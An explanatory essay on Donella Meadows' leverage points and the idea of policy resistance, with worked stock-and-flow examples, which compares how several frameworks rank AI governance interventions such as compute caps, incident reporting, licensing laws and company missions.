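# Meadows' leverage points and policy resistance applied to AI governance

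## Meadows' twelve leverage points and the idea of policy resistance

Donella Meadows (1941–2001) was an American scientist and writer who studied how populations, economies and ecosystems change over time. She was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a best-selling study of the consequences of growth on a finite planet. In 1999 she published a ranking of twelve kinds of places to intervene in a system, which she called leverage points because a small change there can produce a large change in how the whole system behaves. She ranked taxes, subsidies and technical standards among the weakest, and a system's goals and the beliefs behind them among the strongest.

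Meadows worked in system dynamics, a field in which researchers model how quantities accumulate and feed back on one another. Jay Forrester, a professor of management, founded the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, and Meadows learned it from him. Its practitioners look for leverage points, and they also worry about policy resistance, which occurs when people and organisations react to a policy in ways that undo some or all of its intended effect.

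Both ideas apply to AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements through which people try to steer artificial intelligence. Someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI can push for a legal threshold on computing power, a ban on chip exports, a duty to publish safety information, a different company charter, or a slower pace for the whole industry. Meadows' ranking is one way to compare these options. Policy resistance adds the question of who will push back, and how hard. Both ideas rest on a few concepts that Meadows liked to explain with a bathtub.

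### Stocks, flows, delays and loops

Meadows' *Thinking in Systems* (2009), a primer that colleagues published after her death, begins with stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a tub, money in a bank or trees in a forest. Flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. In her example, a tub holding 50 gallons drains at five gallons a minute, leaving 25 gallons after five minutes. If the tap then adds five gallons a minute, the level stays at 25, although water keeps running through the tub. Meadows calls this dynamic equilibrium. Inflow must exceed outflow for the level to return to 50.

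People are bad at working out how a stock changes from its inflows and outflows. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, described a test in which graduate students at an elite business school were given a graph of the water flowing into and out of a tub and asked to draw the amount of water in it over time. The task takes only simple arithmetic, but they averaged 46%. On this and similar problems, many people drew curves that would require water to appear from nowhere or vanish.

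A stock usually changes slowly even when its flows change overnight. An economy full of oil-burning furnaces can't switch fuels the week the oil price jumps. Similarly, a ban on new chip sales reduces the inflow of chips but doesn't remove those already in data centres.

A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own flows. A balancing loop pushes the stock towards a goal, and the standard example is a thermostat. Meadows simulated a house with the thermostat at 18°C and the air outside at 10°C. The furnace supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall, and the house loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside temperatures. With her numbers for a normal house, the room settles at about 17.3°C. It can't stay at 18°C, because the furnace would shut off while heat kept leaking. The same calculation with her leak rate for a draughty house gives about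 16.2°C. A balancing loop can therefore work properly and still fall short of its goal, by an amount that depends on what drains the stock. People compensate for the shortfall by setting the thermostat a bit higher than the temperature they want.

In a reinforcing loop, growth causes more growth. For example, $100 left in a bank for twelve years grows to about $127 at 2% interest and about $314 at 10%. The interest rate sets the loop's gain, meaning how strongly the loop amplifies a change on each turn. Most real stocks are affected by several loops at once, and their behavior depends on which loop is strongest at the moment. In 2007, the world had about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people, so the reinforcing loop of births dominated. If the death rate rose to 30, the balancing loop of deaths would dominate instead.

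The last factor is delay. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she kept overcorrecting and the water swung between too hot and too cold. Balancing loops tend to swing like this when the signal or the response comes late. Power plants take several years to build and last perhaps thirty, and electricity companies nearly everywhere alternate between too much capacity and too little. Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the thing being controlled changes, so a two-year wait for a regulation may be harmless in one industry and far too long in a faster-changing one.

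### From a flip chart to twelve points

Forrester liked to say that he would analyse a company, find the leverage point where a small change would have the most effect, and then discover that the staff already knew about it and were all pushing it in the wrong direction.

Meadows described the origin of her list in a winter 1997 article for the magazine *Whole Earth*, which Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted. She grew angry in a meeting about the new global trade regime of the 1990s because she thought people were inventing a huge system with no idea how it would behave, and that the control measures under discussion were "puny". She went to the flip chart and, to her own surprise as well as everyone else's, wrote down nine places to intervene in a system, with numbers at the bottom and mindsets at the top.

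Meadows' ranking started as an outburst. She fairly described it as a distillation of decades of modelling by many people, but she never offered a test of the order. She told readers to treat it as an invitation to think more broadly, not as a recipe.

The 1999 version has three more items. In 1997 she had discussed the size of buffers as an aside under material stocks, and the length of delays as a special kind of number. Each now got a place of its own. She had also tacked on an apologetic item zero, the power to transcend paradigms, and this became number 1. *Thinking in Systems* has the same twelve, and they run from weakest to strongest:

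| No. | Leverage point | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers (parameters) | Taxes, subsidies, standards and other constants that set the size of a flow |
| 11 | Buffers | The size of a stabilising stock relative to its flows; lakes flood less often than rivers |
| 10 | Stock-and-flow structure | The physical layout, such as Hungarian roads that sent all cross-country traffic through Budapest |
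| 9 | Delays | How long information or a response takes, relative to how fast the system changes |
| 8 | Balancing loops | How strong the corrective feedback is, relative to the disturbance it has to correct |
| 7 | Reinforcing loops | The gain of the loops that drive growth or collapse |
| 6 | Information flows | Who has access to which information |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints |
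| 4 | Self-organisation | The power to add to or change the system's own structure |
| 3 | Goals | The purpose or function of the whole system |
| 2 | Paradigms | The shared assumptions from which goals, rules and structure arise |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | The ability to hold every paradigm loosely, one's own included |

### Numbers and physical structure

Parameters are the numbers that set how fast things flow into and out of a system. Meadows observed that Congress and the president fight over tax rates and spending lines, but whoever wins, the national debt keeps growing, just at a different rate. Minimum wages, air-quality standards and bank charges are also parameters. Replacing the people in charge belongs in the same group, because new people working from the same information and under the same rules will act much as their predecessors did.

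Meadows guessed that at least 90% of political attention, and possibly 99%, goes to parameters. She granted that they matter a great deal in the short term and to the people directly affected, but argued that changing them rarely changes a system's pattern of behaviour. One of her examples was Los Angeles, which had the world's strictest air-pollution standards for decades and air that was less dirty but still not clean. The example is less damning than she seems to have thought, because less dirty air is a real benefit to the people who breathe it, and it looks like a poor result only if the standards were expected to end smog.

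A parameter does gain leverage, however, when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. This exception matters a lot for AI, where many proposals include a number. Interest rates and birth rates, for example, set the gain of reinforcing loops, so changing them changes how fast everything downstream grows. Where a numerical rule belongs on the list therefore depends on what the number controls. Meadows thought such critical numbers were much rarer than people suppose, because most systems run well away from the sensitive ranges.

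Buffers, physical structure and delays (numbers 11, 10 and 9) rank low for a different reason. Meadows said they can have enormous effects, but she put them near the bottom because people can seldom change them. A dam's capacity is fixed once it is built, and an inefficient car fleet takes ten to twenty years to turn over. The ranking therefore combines how much a change would do with how feasible it is. For physical structure, she thought the real leverage was in designing it properly in the first place, so it would rank higher in an industry that is still building its infrastructure.

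### Loops, information and rules

A balancing loop has to be strong enough for the disturbance it corrects. A thermostat can keep a room warm on a cold day, but not with all the windows open. Traditional limits on fishing worked until boats had sonar and drift nets. Meadows also warned against removing loops that are rarely used, such as the emergency cooling system in a nuclear plant. People remove them because they look wasteful and see no effect for years, until the system meets conditions it can no longer survive.

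Meadows ranked reinforcing loops one place above balancing loops because she thought slowing growth was usually more effective than strengthening the balancing loops that limit it. She compared this to driving too fast, when it is better to ease off than to call for more responsive brakes. Slower growth also gives balancing loops, which act with delays, time to work. In society, she worried most about reinforcing loops in which winning a competition supplies the means to win the next one. An antipoverty programme is a weak balancing loop that counteracts such a process, whereas inheritance taxes and good public schools reduce its gain.

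Information flows rank above both kinds of loop, since a new flow of information can create a loop where none existed. Meadows' favourite illustration was a Dutch suburb of identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and some with it in the front hall, where residents saw it every day. Households with the meter in the hall used about 30% less electricity, though she told this as something of a legend, with the words "the story goes". Her 1997 article also cites a 1986 US requirement that factories report their releases of hazardous air pollutants. The requirement set no limits or fines, but emissions fell 40% by 1990.

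Information has to reach the right people in a compelling form. If all the users of an aquifer learn that the water level is dropping, they may race to pump out what remains. A water price that rises steeply once pumping exceeds the natural refill would work better. Transparency is therefore not good in itself, and telling competitors in a race that others are ahead may make them speed up.

Rules define what people in a system may do and what happens if they break them. To show the power of rules, Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where students graded the teachers, or where nobody got a degree and people left when they had learned what they came for. Constitutions are strong rules, ordinary laws are weaker, and informal agreements are weaker still. She advised looking at who has power over the rules. Lobbyists gather when Congress writes laws because they want to influence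 the rules. A trade regime prompted her list of leverage points, and she objected that corporations had designed its rules for their own benefit and shut out feedback from everyone else.

Elsewhere in the book she described rule beating, a trap in which people follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Her remedy was to redesign the rule so that their ingenuity serves that purpose.

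### Self-organisation, goals and paradigms

Self-organisation (number 4) is a system's ability to change anything lower on the list on its own, including by adding new physical parts, loops and rules. The immune system does this when it develops a response to a microbe it has not encountered before, and economies do it through technical advances. Supporting self-organisation means tolerating variety and experiment, which Meadows noted is unpopular because it means giving up control.

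The next leverage point is a system's goal. Meadows counted the goals of individual parts, such as a thermostat, as leverage points for those parts, but she saw more leverage in the purpose of the whole system. She insisted on inferring that purpose from behaviour. If a government proclaims its love of the environment but spends almost nothing on it, she would conclude that environmental protection is not its goal. Most companies would say their goal is to make a profit, but she thought profit was only a condition for staying in business and the actual goal was to grow and control their surroundings. When a system's goal is wrong, everything lower on the list serves that goal, including clever rules and good information.

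Meadows made an exception here to her remark about new hands on old taps, because a leader at the very top can sometimes change the goal itself. Her example was Ronald Reagan's campaign against big government, though she added that the growing power of corporations had helped make his success possible.

Paradigms are the assumptions that nobody states because everybody holds them, such as that growth is good or that one can own land. Forrester used to say that people share an idea of a fair distribution of the tax burden, and that however the legislature writes the tax code, exemptions, cheating and constant attacks on the rules bring actual payments close to that idea. If he is right, a reform that doesn't change the shared idea will tend to be undone.

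Meadows ranked paradigms high on her list of leverage points, although she conceded that societies resist challenges to their paradigms harder than anything else. She argued that changing a paradigm takes no construction and little money, and that in one person it can happen in a moment. Her method for changing a society's paradigm came from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. It involves repeatedly pointing out the failures of the old view, speaking with assurance from the new one, putting people who hold the new view in visible positions, and working with the open-minded middle instead of the diehards. Transcending paradigms, at number 1, is closer to a spiritual discipline than to a policy option. It means accepting that no worldview is true, and then choosing whichever one serves the purpose at hand.

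### Her caveats

Meadows hedged the list more than most people who use it do. She called it tentative and its order "slithery", and wrote that every item has exceptions. She admitted that years of thinking about the list had not given her special skill at using it, and that she spent her time trying whichever leverage points she could reach, high or low on the list.

Meadows' most important qualification is that the higher the leverage point, the more the system resists changing it. A change at a higher point would therefore have a larger effect but is less likely to happen. She gave no rule for weighing effect against likelihood, so the ranking alone can't settle where an advocate with limited time and money should push. It also doesn't show which direction to push. The company staff Forrester described had found the right leverage point but were making things worse by pushing it in the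 wrong direction.

### Policy resistance

Long before Meadows published her list, Forrester (1971) argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that social systems barely respond to most of the policies people try, and that their few sensitive points are usually not where people look. He also argued that policies that help within five or ten years often do harm later, while those that help in the long run may look bad at first.

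His main example came from a computer model of a city. If the government builds cheap housing in a depressed area, people on low incomes move in until there are so few jobs per person that living standards drop far enough to stop the inflow. Any other improvement would be offset in the same way, because people move to whichever place is slightly better and their arrival makes it worse. This is a balancing loop, and nobody in it is trying to defeat the housing policy. This kind of reaction is called compensating feedback. Actors pursue their own goals, and their combined actions push the stock back to where it was.

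Forrester found the same pattern in a simple model of the whole world. In one run, which also raised investment by 20%, he halved the normal birth rate in 1970. Population began to fall, and food and living standards per person improved, but this improvement then caused population to grow again. He concluded that a birth-control programme's early success could cause it to fail.

These results come from models that Forrester built from assumptions about how the parts connect, without fitting them statistically to historical data. They show that compensation can follow from plausible assumptions, but not how large it is in any actual city. Meadows recalled that people derided Forrester over the housing result and noted that many cities later tore such projects down. The demolitions are weak support for his result, since a city may demolish a housing project for many reasons.

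Sterman, another MIT system dynamicist, gave the now-standard definition of policy resistance as the tendency of an intervention to fail because of how the system responds to it. One of his examples is low-tar cigarettes. Smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so they smoked more of them, took longer and more frequent drags, and held the smoke in their lungs. They ended up taking in more carcinogens and carbon monoxide than before. His examples also include cases without a human opponent, such as bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, so policy resistance is a broader concept than compensating feedback.

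Sterman and Meadows emphasized different causes of policy resistance. For Sterman, the root is that the world is more complicated than our mental models, so people overlook the feedbacks that will undo their work. Meadows agreed that everyone sees only part of the system, but for her the trap arises when actors have conflicting goals. In her example of a city's illegal drug supply, addicts want the supply high, the police want it low, and dealers want it in the middle, where prices suit them. If the police cut imports, street prices rise, and suppliers spend the extra profit on planes and boats to get past the patrols. Everyone works harder, but the supply hardly changes. The more effective a policy is, the further it moves the stock from what the other actors want, and the more strongly they resist.

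A better model should help when policy resistance comes from ignorance, but when it comes from conflict, policymakers will still face the reaction even if they forecast it perfectly.

Romania is Meadows' grimmest example. In 1967, by her account, the government decided the country needed more people and abruptly banned abortion for women under 45. The birth rate tripled, so the ban would have looked like a success after its first year. The rate then slowly fell nearly to its old level, though contraception and abortion both remained illegal. Women turned to dangerous illegal abortions, which tripled the rate of death in pregnancy and childbirth, and many families who couldn't afford their children left them in orphanages. Families undid the policy without needing to organise, because each pursued its own goal for family size.

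Meadows considered three ways of dealing with resistance. A government can try to overpower it, which works only as long as the government keeps up the pressure. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, did this until a revolution overthrew and executed him, and the new government's first act was to repeal the ban. A government can also drop the policy, on the reasoning that much of the trouble is a reaction to it, as the United States did when it ended Prohibition in 1933. Meadows preferred the third way, finding a larger goal that the actors share.

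As examples, Meadows pointed to two other countries worried about low birth rates. Hungary learned that cramped housing was one reason for small families and rewarded larger families with more living space. This worked only partly, because there were other reasons too. Sweden in the 1930s looked for a goal that the government and its people shared, and settled on the quality of children's lives, meaning that every child should be wanted and cared for. Its policy included free contraception and abortion, along with better health care and schooling. Swedish birth rates have since gone up and down without causing alarm. Sweden gave up the goal of a higher birth rate rather than overcoming resistance to it. Meadows would probably have accepted that description, and she admitted that a shared goal doesn't always exist.

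### Measuring the reaction: offset and backfire

A small model makes it possible to calculate how much of a policy's effect a reaction undoes. It starts with a stock of 200 units, such as chips in a country's data centres. Each year 50 new units arrive and 25% of the stock, also 50 units, wears out, so the stock holds steady. A policy then removes 25 units a year.

With no reaction, the stock falls until yearly wear equals the remaining net inflow of 25 units. That happens at 100 units, because wear is 25% of the stock each year. The policy's direct effect is a drop of 100 units.

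If other actors want to keep the stock at 200 and each year replace 75% of any shortfall, the stock settles at 175. At that level the shortfall is 25 units, so they add 18.75 units to the usual 50. These additions equal the 25 units the policy removes plus the 43.75 lost to wear. The stock therefore falls by 25 units instead of 100. The offset, meaning the share of the policy's direct effect that reactions undo, is 75%.

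In general, the gap settles at the yearly removal divided by the sum of the wear rate and the replacement rate, here 25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25. The offset equals the replacement rate divided by that same sum. Here the offset is 75%, the same as the replacement rate, only because the two rates add up to 1. If actors replaced only 25% of the gap each year, the stock would settle at 150, an offset of 50%. The stock never returns to 200 for the same reason that Meadows' room never reached 18°C. The replacement effort depends on the gap, so if the gap closed, the effort would stop while the policy kept removing units.

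The path over time is as instructive as the end point:

| Years after the policy starts | Stock, no reaction | Stock, with reaction | Share of the effect undone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 | 0% |
| 2 | 156 | 175 | 43% |
| 5 | 124 | 175 | 67% |
| 10 | 106 | 175 | 74% |
| Long run | 100 | 175 | 75% |

After one year the two cases are identical, because the others respond only after a gap has opened. An evaluation at that point would show the policy working exactly as planned. To overcome the resistance and still reach 100, a government would have to remove 100 units a year instead of 25.

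So far, the others have reacted with a yearly effort proportional to the gap. Suppose instead that they build factories, adding a little capacity in every year that the stock is below 200, and keep what they have built. Capacity then grows as long as a gap remains, so the stock can settle only at 200, where 25 units a year of new output exactly cancel the policy, an offset of 100%. This takes time, so the policy might still provide some valuable years of lower stock, but the stock eventually returns to 200. If the government then dropped the policy and the new factories kept running, 75 units a year would arrive and the stock would rise toward 300.

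Building can also continue past the old level, because factory owners want to sell, costs fall with practice, and a state that has suffered one cut-off may want to protect itself against another. If added capacity reached 35 units a year with the policy still in force, the stock would settle at 240, which is 40 units above where it started, and the offset would be 140%. An offset above 100% is called a backfire, because the policy has left its makers further from their aim than if they had done nothing.

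All of this assumes that the stock would have stayed at 200 without the policy. Real stocks are rarely that steady, so the calculation has to start from what would have happened otherwise. If demand was already rising, and 65 units a year would have arrived instead of 50, the stock would have climbed to 260 without a policy and settled at 160 with the policy and no reaction. An observed stock of 240 is then a drop of 20 where 100 was possible, so the policy was a modest success with 80% of its potential effect offset. If the stock would have stayed at 200, the same 240 means the policy backfired. Nobody can directly observe which assumption is true.

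## How AI interventions have been ranked with Meadows' list

Writers who apply Meadows' list to AI usually shorten it first, because twelve leverage points are a lot to keep in mind and several describe dams and warehouses better than AI companies. They merge the twelve into four or six groups and sort interventions into those. Interventions in the same group then count as equally strong, even if they act on points that Meadows ranked differently.

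### Four zones for responsible AI

*Five Ps* (Nabavi and Browne, 2022) adapts the list for responsible AI, a loose term for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. One of the five Ps is "problem", the choice of how to describe what has gone wrong. The other four are zones in which people can respond, ranked from weakest to strongest as parameter, process, pathway and purpose. Parameter covers tweaks to algorithms and other adjustable features. Process covers the feedback that shapes a system while people design, build and deploy it. Pathway covers who gets information, who sets the rules and who holds power. Purpose covers the goals, values and worldviews behind the system.

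How a problem is described matters because the same fault can lead to interventions in different zones of Meadows' list. If a model misclassifies things, developers can adjust it to reduce the errors, or they can question the assumptions behind building it.

Nabavi and Browne's main example is a social media company, much like Facebook at the time, whose AI spreads misinformation and extremism. In the parameter zone, the company adjusts its algorithms and builds tools that check for bias or explain outputs. Moderation may visibly improve, but if the business depends on engagement, its models keep rewarding inflammatory posts. In the process zone, the company recruits more diverse teams, publishes professional guidelines and offers training, so that more people question assumptions during development. In the pathway zone, it sets up an ethics review board and makes particular staff responsible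 for keeping products in line with its principles. In the purpose zone, it replaces maximising engagement with a goal such as truth-seeking or social cohesion. Nabavi and Browne point to Polis, an experimental platform designed to maximise consensus among its users.

They doubt that a for-profit company would go that far by itself, since it is unlikely to support changes that cut its revenue. On their account, the company therefore has the least incentive to make the changes that would have the most effect.

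Nabavi and Browne also claim in the preprint that tweaking algorithms would have no direct impact on misinformation as long as the company cares only about engagement. This seems too strong. The weights in a recommendation algorithm are numbers, but they determine how much extra exposure a post gets from each reaction to it. That makes them the gain of a reinforcing loop, which is the kind of number Meadows made an exception for. Nabavi and Browne argue more convincingly that a company that depends on engagement for its income has little reason to change those weights.

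In 2022 they concluded that most responsible-AI initiatives were low-order, meaning short-term fixes and adjustments to parameters. They based this on cited examples rather than a count. The examples were mostly software tools and research on explaining models or reducing bias, and engineering papers naturally describe engineering fixes. They also mentioned that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was tracking more than 300 AI policy initiatives, but they did not sort these into zones. By their own definition, laws and transparency policies belong in the pathway zone, so a count that included those 300 might have given a quite different result.

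The journal version, *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (Nabavi and Browne, 2023), drops the claim about the majority and the claim that tweaks have no direct impact. It states that they generated and analysed no data.

Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, used the same zones to ask what stops organisations from acting responsibly, and identified four barriers from the literature. Developers think of their tools as neutral, so they don't feel responsible for how others use them. Employees see ethical problems but lack the power to act. Each team builds one module and assumes that someone further along the supply chain is responsible for dealing with any harm. Some organisations have a culture that values speed and growth over care. Ruster found that these barriers were spread across all four zones, while technical approaches, such as IBM's toolkit for finding bias in datasets, reached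 only the parameter and process zones.

The barrier about power shows why this could matter. Ruster cites Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers could spot a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. A better toolkit would do little for the many who kept quiet because they feared losing their income, future job prospects or visa.

Still, Ruster too synthesised literature without counting, and the mismatch comes partly from the paper's definitions. It defines a technical problem as one that people can solve with known methods and within an organisation's current structures. Since the pathway zone consists of structures, an approach that leaves them alone can hardly reach it. Ruster also classes audits and impact assessments as technical, although an audit that informs outsiders would belong in the pathway zone because it changes who has access to information.

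Ruster proposes six alternatives, including an independent ethics board that gives companies a code and audits them regularly, and Indigenous approaches in which communities control data about themselves. Five of the six reach the purpose zone. Ruster bases the argument for them on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's principle that responses to a complex system must be at least as varied as the problems it produces. That principle supports working in all four zones, without giving priority to the top one.

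### Six steps, four levels and an unranked list

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, built its version for social media platforms. It has six steps, and the Center expects both impact and difficulty to rise from one to the next:

1. Platform changes, such as a prompt to read an article before sharing it.
2. Internal governance, such as bonuses for improving users' wellbeing instead of their engagement.
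3. External regulation, such as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR.
4. Business model, such as a switch to subscriptions.
5. Economic goal, such as making Facebook a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose as well as to profit.
6. Operating paradigm, such as the decades-long change in which people came to see cigarettes as deadly instead of cool.

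Meadows sorted interventions by the part of the system they change. The Center does the same in its later steps, but in its early steps it sorts them by who makes the change (designers, managers or legislators), so the steps overlap. The Center notes that a business model may change because of a new regulation, a costly lawsuit or a decision by Apple to limit tracking on its phones. When a regulation causes the change, it makes little sense to ask whether the regulation or the new business model has more leverage. Information flows have no step of their own.

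A later version, the Center for Humane Technology's *Solutions Overview*, keeps the six steps. The Center puts culture at the top because culture influences everything below it. The Center also wants people to work on several steps at once, so it wouldn't consider it a mistake for a campaigner to push for small design changes, provided that someone else is working on the business model.

The blogger s1m0n used Meadows' list to sort AI safety work into parameters, feedback, design and intent. *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, the essay that presents this ranking, was written largely by an AI under s1m0n's direction. Parameters include caps on computing power, better training procedures and limits on how toxic a model's output may be. Feedback includes monitoring deployed models and requiring AI developers to disclose incidents. Design includes laws, research funding, international institutions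 and company charters that commit to safety. Intent includes the goal of the whole AI industry, which s1m0n would like to move from capability and profit towards human and ecological wellbeing.

s1m0n's argument about parameters comes close to policy resistance. If competition rewards companies for deploying powerful AI, they will find ways around a compute cap, and regulators will spend their time closing loopholes. s1m0n still considers work on parameters essential for reducing immediate risks and buying time.

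Some of the sorting looks arbitrary. Better training procedures are listed as parameters, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is listed as feedback, though it is also a training procedure. In it, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. The worldwide ban on chemical weapons is listed as an example of transcending paradigms, Meadows' highest leverage point, but it is a treaty and could equally well count as a rule.

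*Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) uses Meadows' vocabulary but doesn't rank its leverage points. Tallam describes a reinforcing loop in which an algorithm labels a group as high-risk, lenders and police treat its members accordingly, and the resulting data seem to confirm the label. Regular audits can act as a balancing loop against this. Tallam names three leverage points for AI governance: transparent data practices, involving a wide range of stakeholders, and routine audits with continuous monitoring. Tallam promises that these will bring improvements without "radical, disruptive measures".

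Tallam keeps Meadows' claim that small changes can have large effects but leaves out her warning about resistance. If an audit stopped a profitable form of discrimination by a lender, the lender would probably fight the audit.

### The same four interventions in each scheme

Four proposals show how much the choice of scheme matters. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Mandatory incident reporting requires developers to tell a regulator when a system causes or nearly causes harm. A licensing law forbids training or releasing certain models without a permit. The fourth is for a company to change its mission, for instance from building the most capable AI to building AI that benefits the public.

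| Intervention | Meadows' list | Nabavi and Browne (four zones) | s1m0n (four levels) | Center for Humane Technology (six steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 12, numbers | 1, parameter, or 3, pathway | 1, parameters | 3, external regulation |
| Mandatory incident reports | 6, information flows | 3, pathway | 2, feedback | 3, external regulation |
| Licensing law | 5, rules | 3, pathway | 3, design | 3, external regulation |
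| Changed company mission | 3, goals, or lower | 4, purpose | 4, intent, or 3, design | 5, economic goal, or 2, internal governance |

Only some of these placements come from the schemes' own examples, and the rest follow from their definitions. s1m0n names compute caps and incident disclosure, and Nabavi and Browne name transparency, legislation and a change of corporate purpose. Meadows' list counts down from 12 to 1, whereas the other three count up.

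The schemes mostly agree on the order of interventions but differ on how far apart they are. All of them put a genuine change of mission at the top, and none ranks anything below the compute cap. For a legislator choosing between incident reports, which are information flows, and a licensing law, which is a rule, Meadows' list puts the licensing law one place higher. Nabavi and Browne rank the two equally because information flows and rules share their pathway zone. The Center's steps also rank them equally, because both are laws. s1m0n groups information flows with feedback loops, which puts the licensing law a full level higher. The compute cap and the licensing law are equal on the Center's steps but two levels apart on s1m0n's.

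Neither side has a deep argument for where it places information flows. Meadows put them between reinforcing loops and rules, so a writer who sorts her twelve points into four groups could reasonably put them with either. Incident reports are the "sensors" of a feedback loop, as s1m0n observes, and a legal duty to report incidents is also a rule about who may know what.

A more serious difficulty is that an intervention's rank within each scheme depends on how one describes it. A compute cap is both a number and a rule with a penalty attached, while a licensing law is a rule that usually needs a number to determine which models require a permit. The two proposals can trade places depending on which part one emphasizes. If more compute leads to better models, more revenue and then more compute, the cap might even belong at number 7 on Meadows' list, among the reinforcing loops, because it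 would slow a loop that drives the whole industry. Whether caps do this in practice depends on how developers respond to them, which no classification can show.

Company missions are ambiguous in a similar way. Nabavi and Browne define purpose by the goals and values of AI developers, so a change in one company's goals or values is enough to reach the top zone. Meadows reserved most of the leverage for the goal of the whole system, and a single company among several competitors is only a part of it. A mission's wording also differs from the goal the company pursues. s1m0n puts safety charters under design, one level below intent. On the Center's steps, a company that rewrites its charter but changes nothing about its profits might reach only internal governance, which ranks below every law. Announcing a new mission could therefore rank as the strongest or the weakest of the four interventions.

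### Coding real policies

Researchers in public health and sustainability have much more experience sorting policies by Meadows' levels than people who write about AI do. They have also counted how many policies fall at each level, which Nabavi and Browne did not do.

Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, searched for empirical studies of how to make food and energy systems more sustainable. They narrowed 1,906 papers down to 301 and coded the interventions that each paper studied or proposed. Of the codes they assigned, 41% were for parameters, 17% for feedbacks, 37% for design and 5% for intent. The low share for intent supports the common complaint that few people work on goals and paradigms, but design was almost as common as parameters, so the results don't support the idea that nearly all effort goes to the bottom of the list.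 The four groups, which Abson had developed earlier with other colleagues, have the same names as s1m0n's but different contents. Abson puts information flows under design and delays under feedbacks, while s1m0n puts information flows under feedbacks and delays under parameters. The same 301 papers would therefore give different percentages under s1m0n's headings.

Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), a research team in Southampton, thought that such groupings hid too much and went back to Meadows' own points. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* applies these points to the plans of ten English local authorities. The team left out transcending paradigms as an unlikely task for local government. They coded most actions as numbers, though two plans included actions at ten of the eleven points they used. The "numbers" included cookery classes, staff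 training and weight-loss programmes, which have little in common with a parameter such as a tax rate. The category seems to have taken in actions with no obvious place elsewhere, which would make the bottom of the list look crowded in almost any field. The team also conceded that many of the actions they had coded as rules could count as numbers, because they were voluntary standards.

In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) coded 168 recommendations from five reports on health inequality and often gave one recommendation several codes. In their table of examples, a call for good early education and childcare for all, with more for those who need it most, illustrates a paradigm, number 2 on Meadows' list. The same call, worded slightly differently to include outreach to disadvantaged families, illustrates a buffer, nine places away at number 11.

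The oddest placements are in *The Public Health 12 framework* (Bolton, Whelan and colleagues, 2022), despite the care its Australian team took to avoid them. The team spent 25 meetings of about two hours each translating the twelve points into public health terms, and revised its definitions until it had a fifth version. It then matched the points to real actions from obesity projects in the state of Victoria, but found no real example of transcending paradigms. Its example of a paradigm change was a water authority's project to make tap water taste better. Its examples for numbers, the lowest point on the list, included a sign on a fridge showing the sugar content of soft drinks. But such a sign shows people the consequences of a choice as they make it, much like the electricity meter in the front hall, Meadows' favourite example of an information flow.

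All these researchers were careful, and several checked their coding with colleagues, but they had little to check it against. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, published in 2025 by a research consortium that works on urban food systems, notes that there is no standardised and widely accepted way to identify leverage points without a quantitative model.

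Another problem is that a writer who codes a case after the event already knows the outcome and can choose the level that explains it. *Where to intervene?* (2025), a chapter in a Queensland University of Technology (QUT) textbook, applies the list to Robodebt. From 2016 to 2020, this Australian government scheme used automated data matching to demand repayments from people on welfare. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so those with irregular earnings got bills for debts they didn't owe. A Royal Commission later found the scheme unlawful.

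The chapter concludes that Robodebt failed because it concentrated on low-leverage changes such as automation and efficiency targets. But its own analysis shows that the government also changed the rules, by reversing the burden of proof so that people had to disprove their debts, and weakened the reviews that used to catch errors. These changes were powerful and did much of the damage. Robodebt fits Meadows' warning that people often push a strong lever in the wrong direction at least as well as it fits the chapter's explanation.

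### Whether higher levels do more

Sorting interventions by level would be useful if those at higher levels had larger effects. Meadows never tested whether they do, and Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, was surprised that so few people had tried to since, although thousands of works have cited Meadows. Murphy observed that the main attempts to build on the list, including Abson's four groups, rearrange it without testing it.

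Murphy also argued that the list leaves out two features of leverage. Leverage is "fractal", because each leverage point is itself a system with leverage points of its own. Passing an AI law, for example, is a high-level change, but the way to get it passed may be to win over one committee chair. Leverage is also relative to the person pushing. In Murphy's example, a policymaker can change rules far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a strong point nearby than for the strongest point in the system. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may be able to start an internal incident log next week but have no influence over a licensing law. If Murphy is right, no single ranking can be correct for everyone, although one could still be correct about how large an effect each change would have once made.

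Vodonick set out to test the list in *Leverage Points in Systemic Change, an Empirical Evaluation of Meadows Taxonomy*, a study of three cohousing communities in Northern California during 2012 and 2013, where residents share facilities and make decisions by consensus. Vodonick interviewed residents, identified moments when a community's ethics had shifted, and looked for the leverage point behind each shift. One community had a simple rule against dogs. After a summer tenant arrived with a friendly dog and a homeowner later fell in love with a dog owner, the residents replaced the rule with a committee that judged dogs and their owners case by case. Some of the approved dogs later barked at visitors, and a long-standing member who was terrified of dogs dropped out of the community.

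Studies like this can show whether Meadows' categories fit the way change happens, and the dog story is a good example of a new rule with an unplanned result. But the interviews cover different disputes, with no common scale for comparing effects, so they can't show that changing a goal does more than changing a number.

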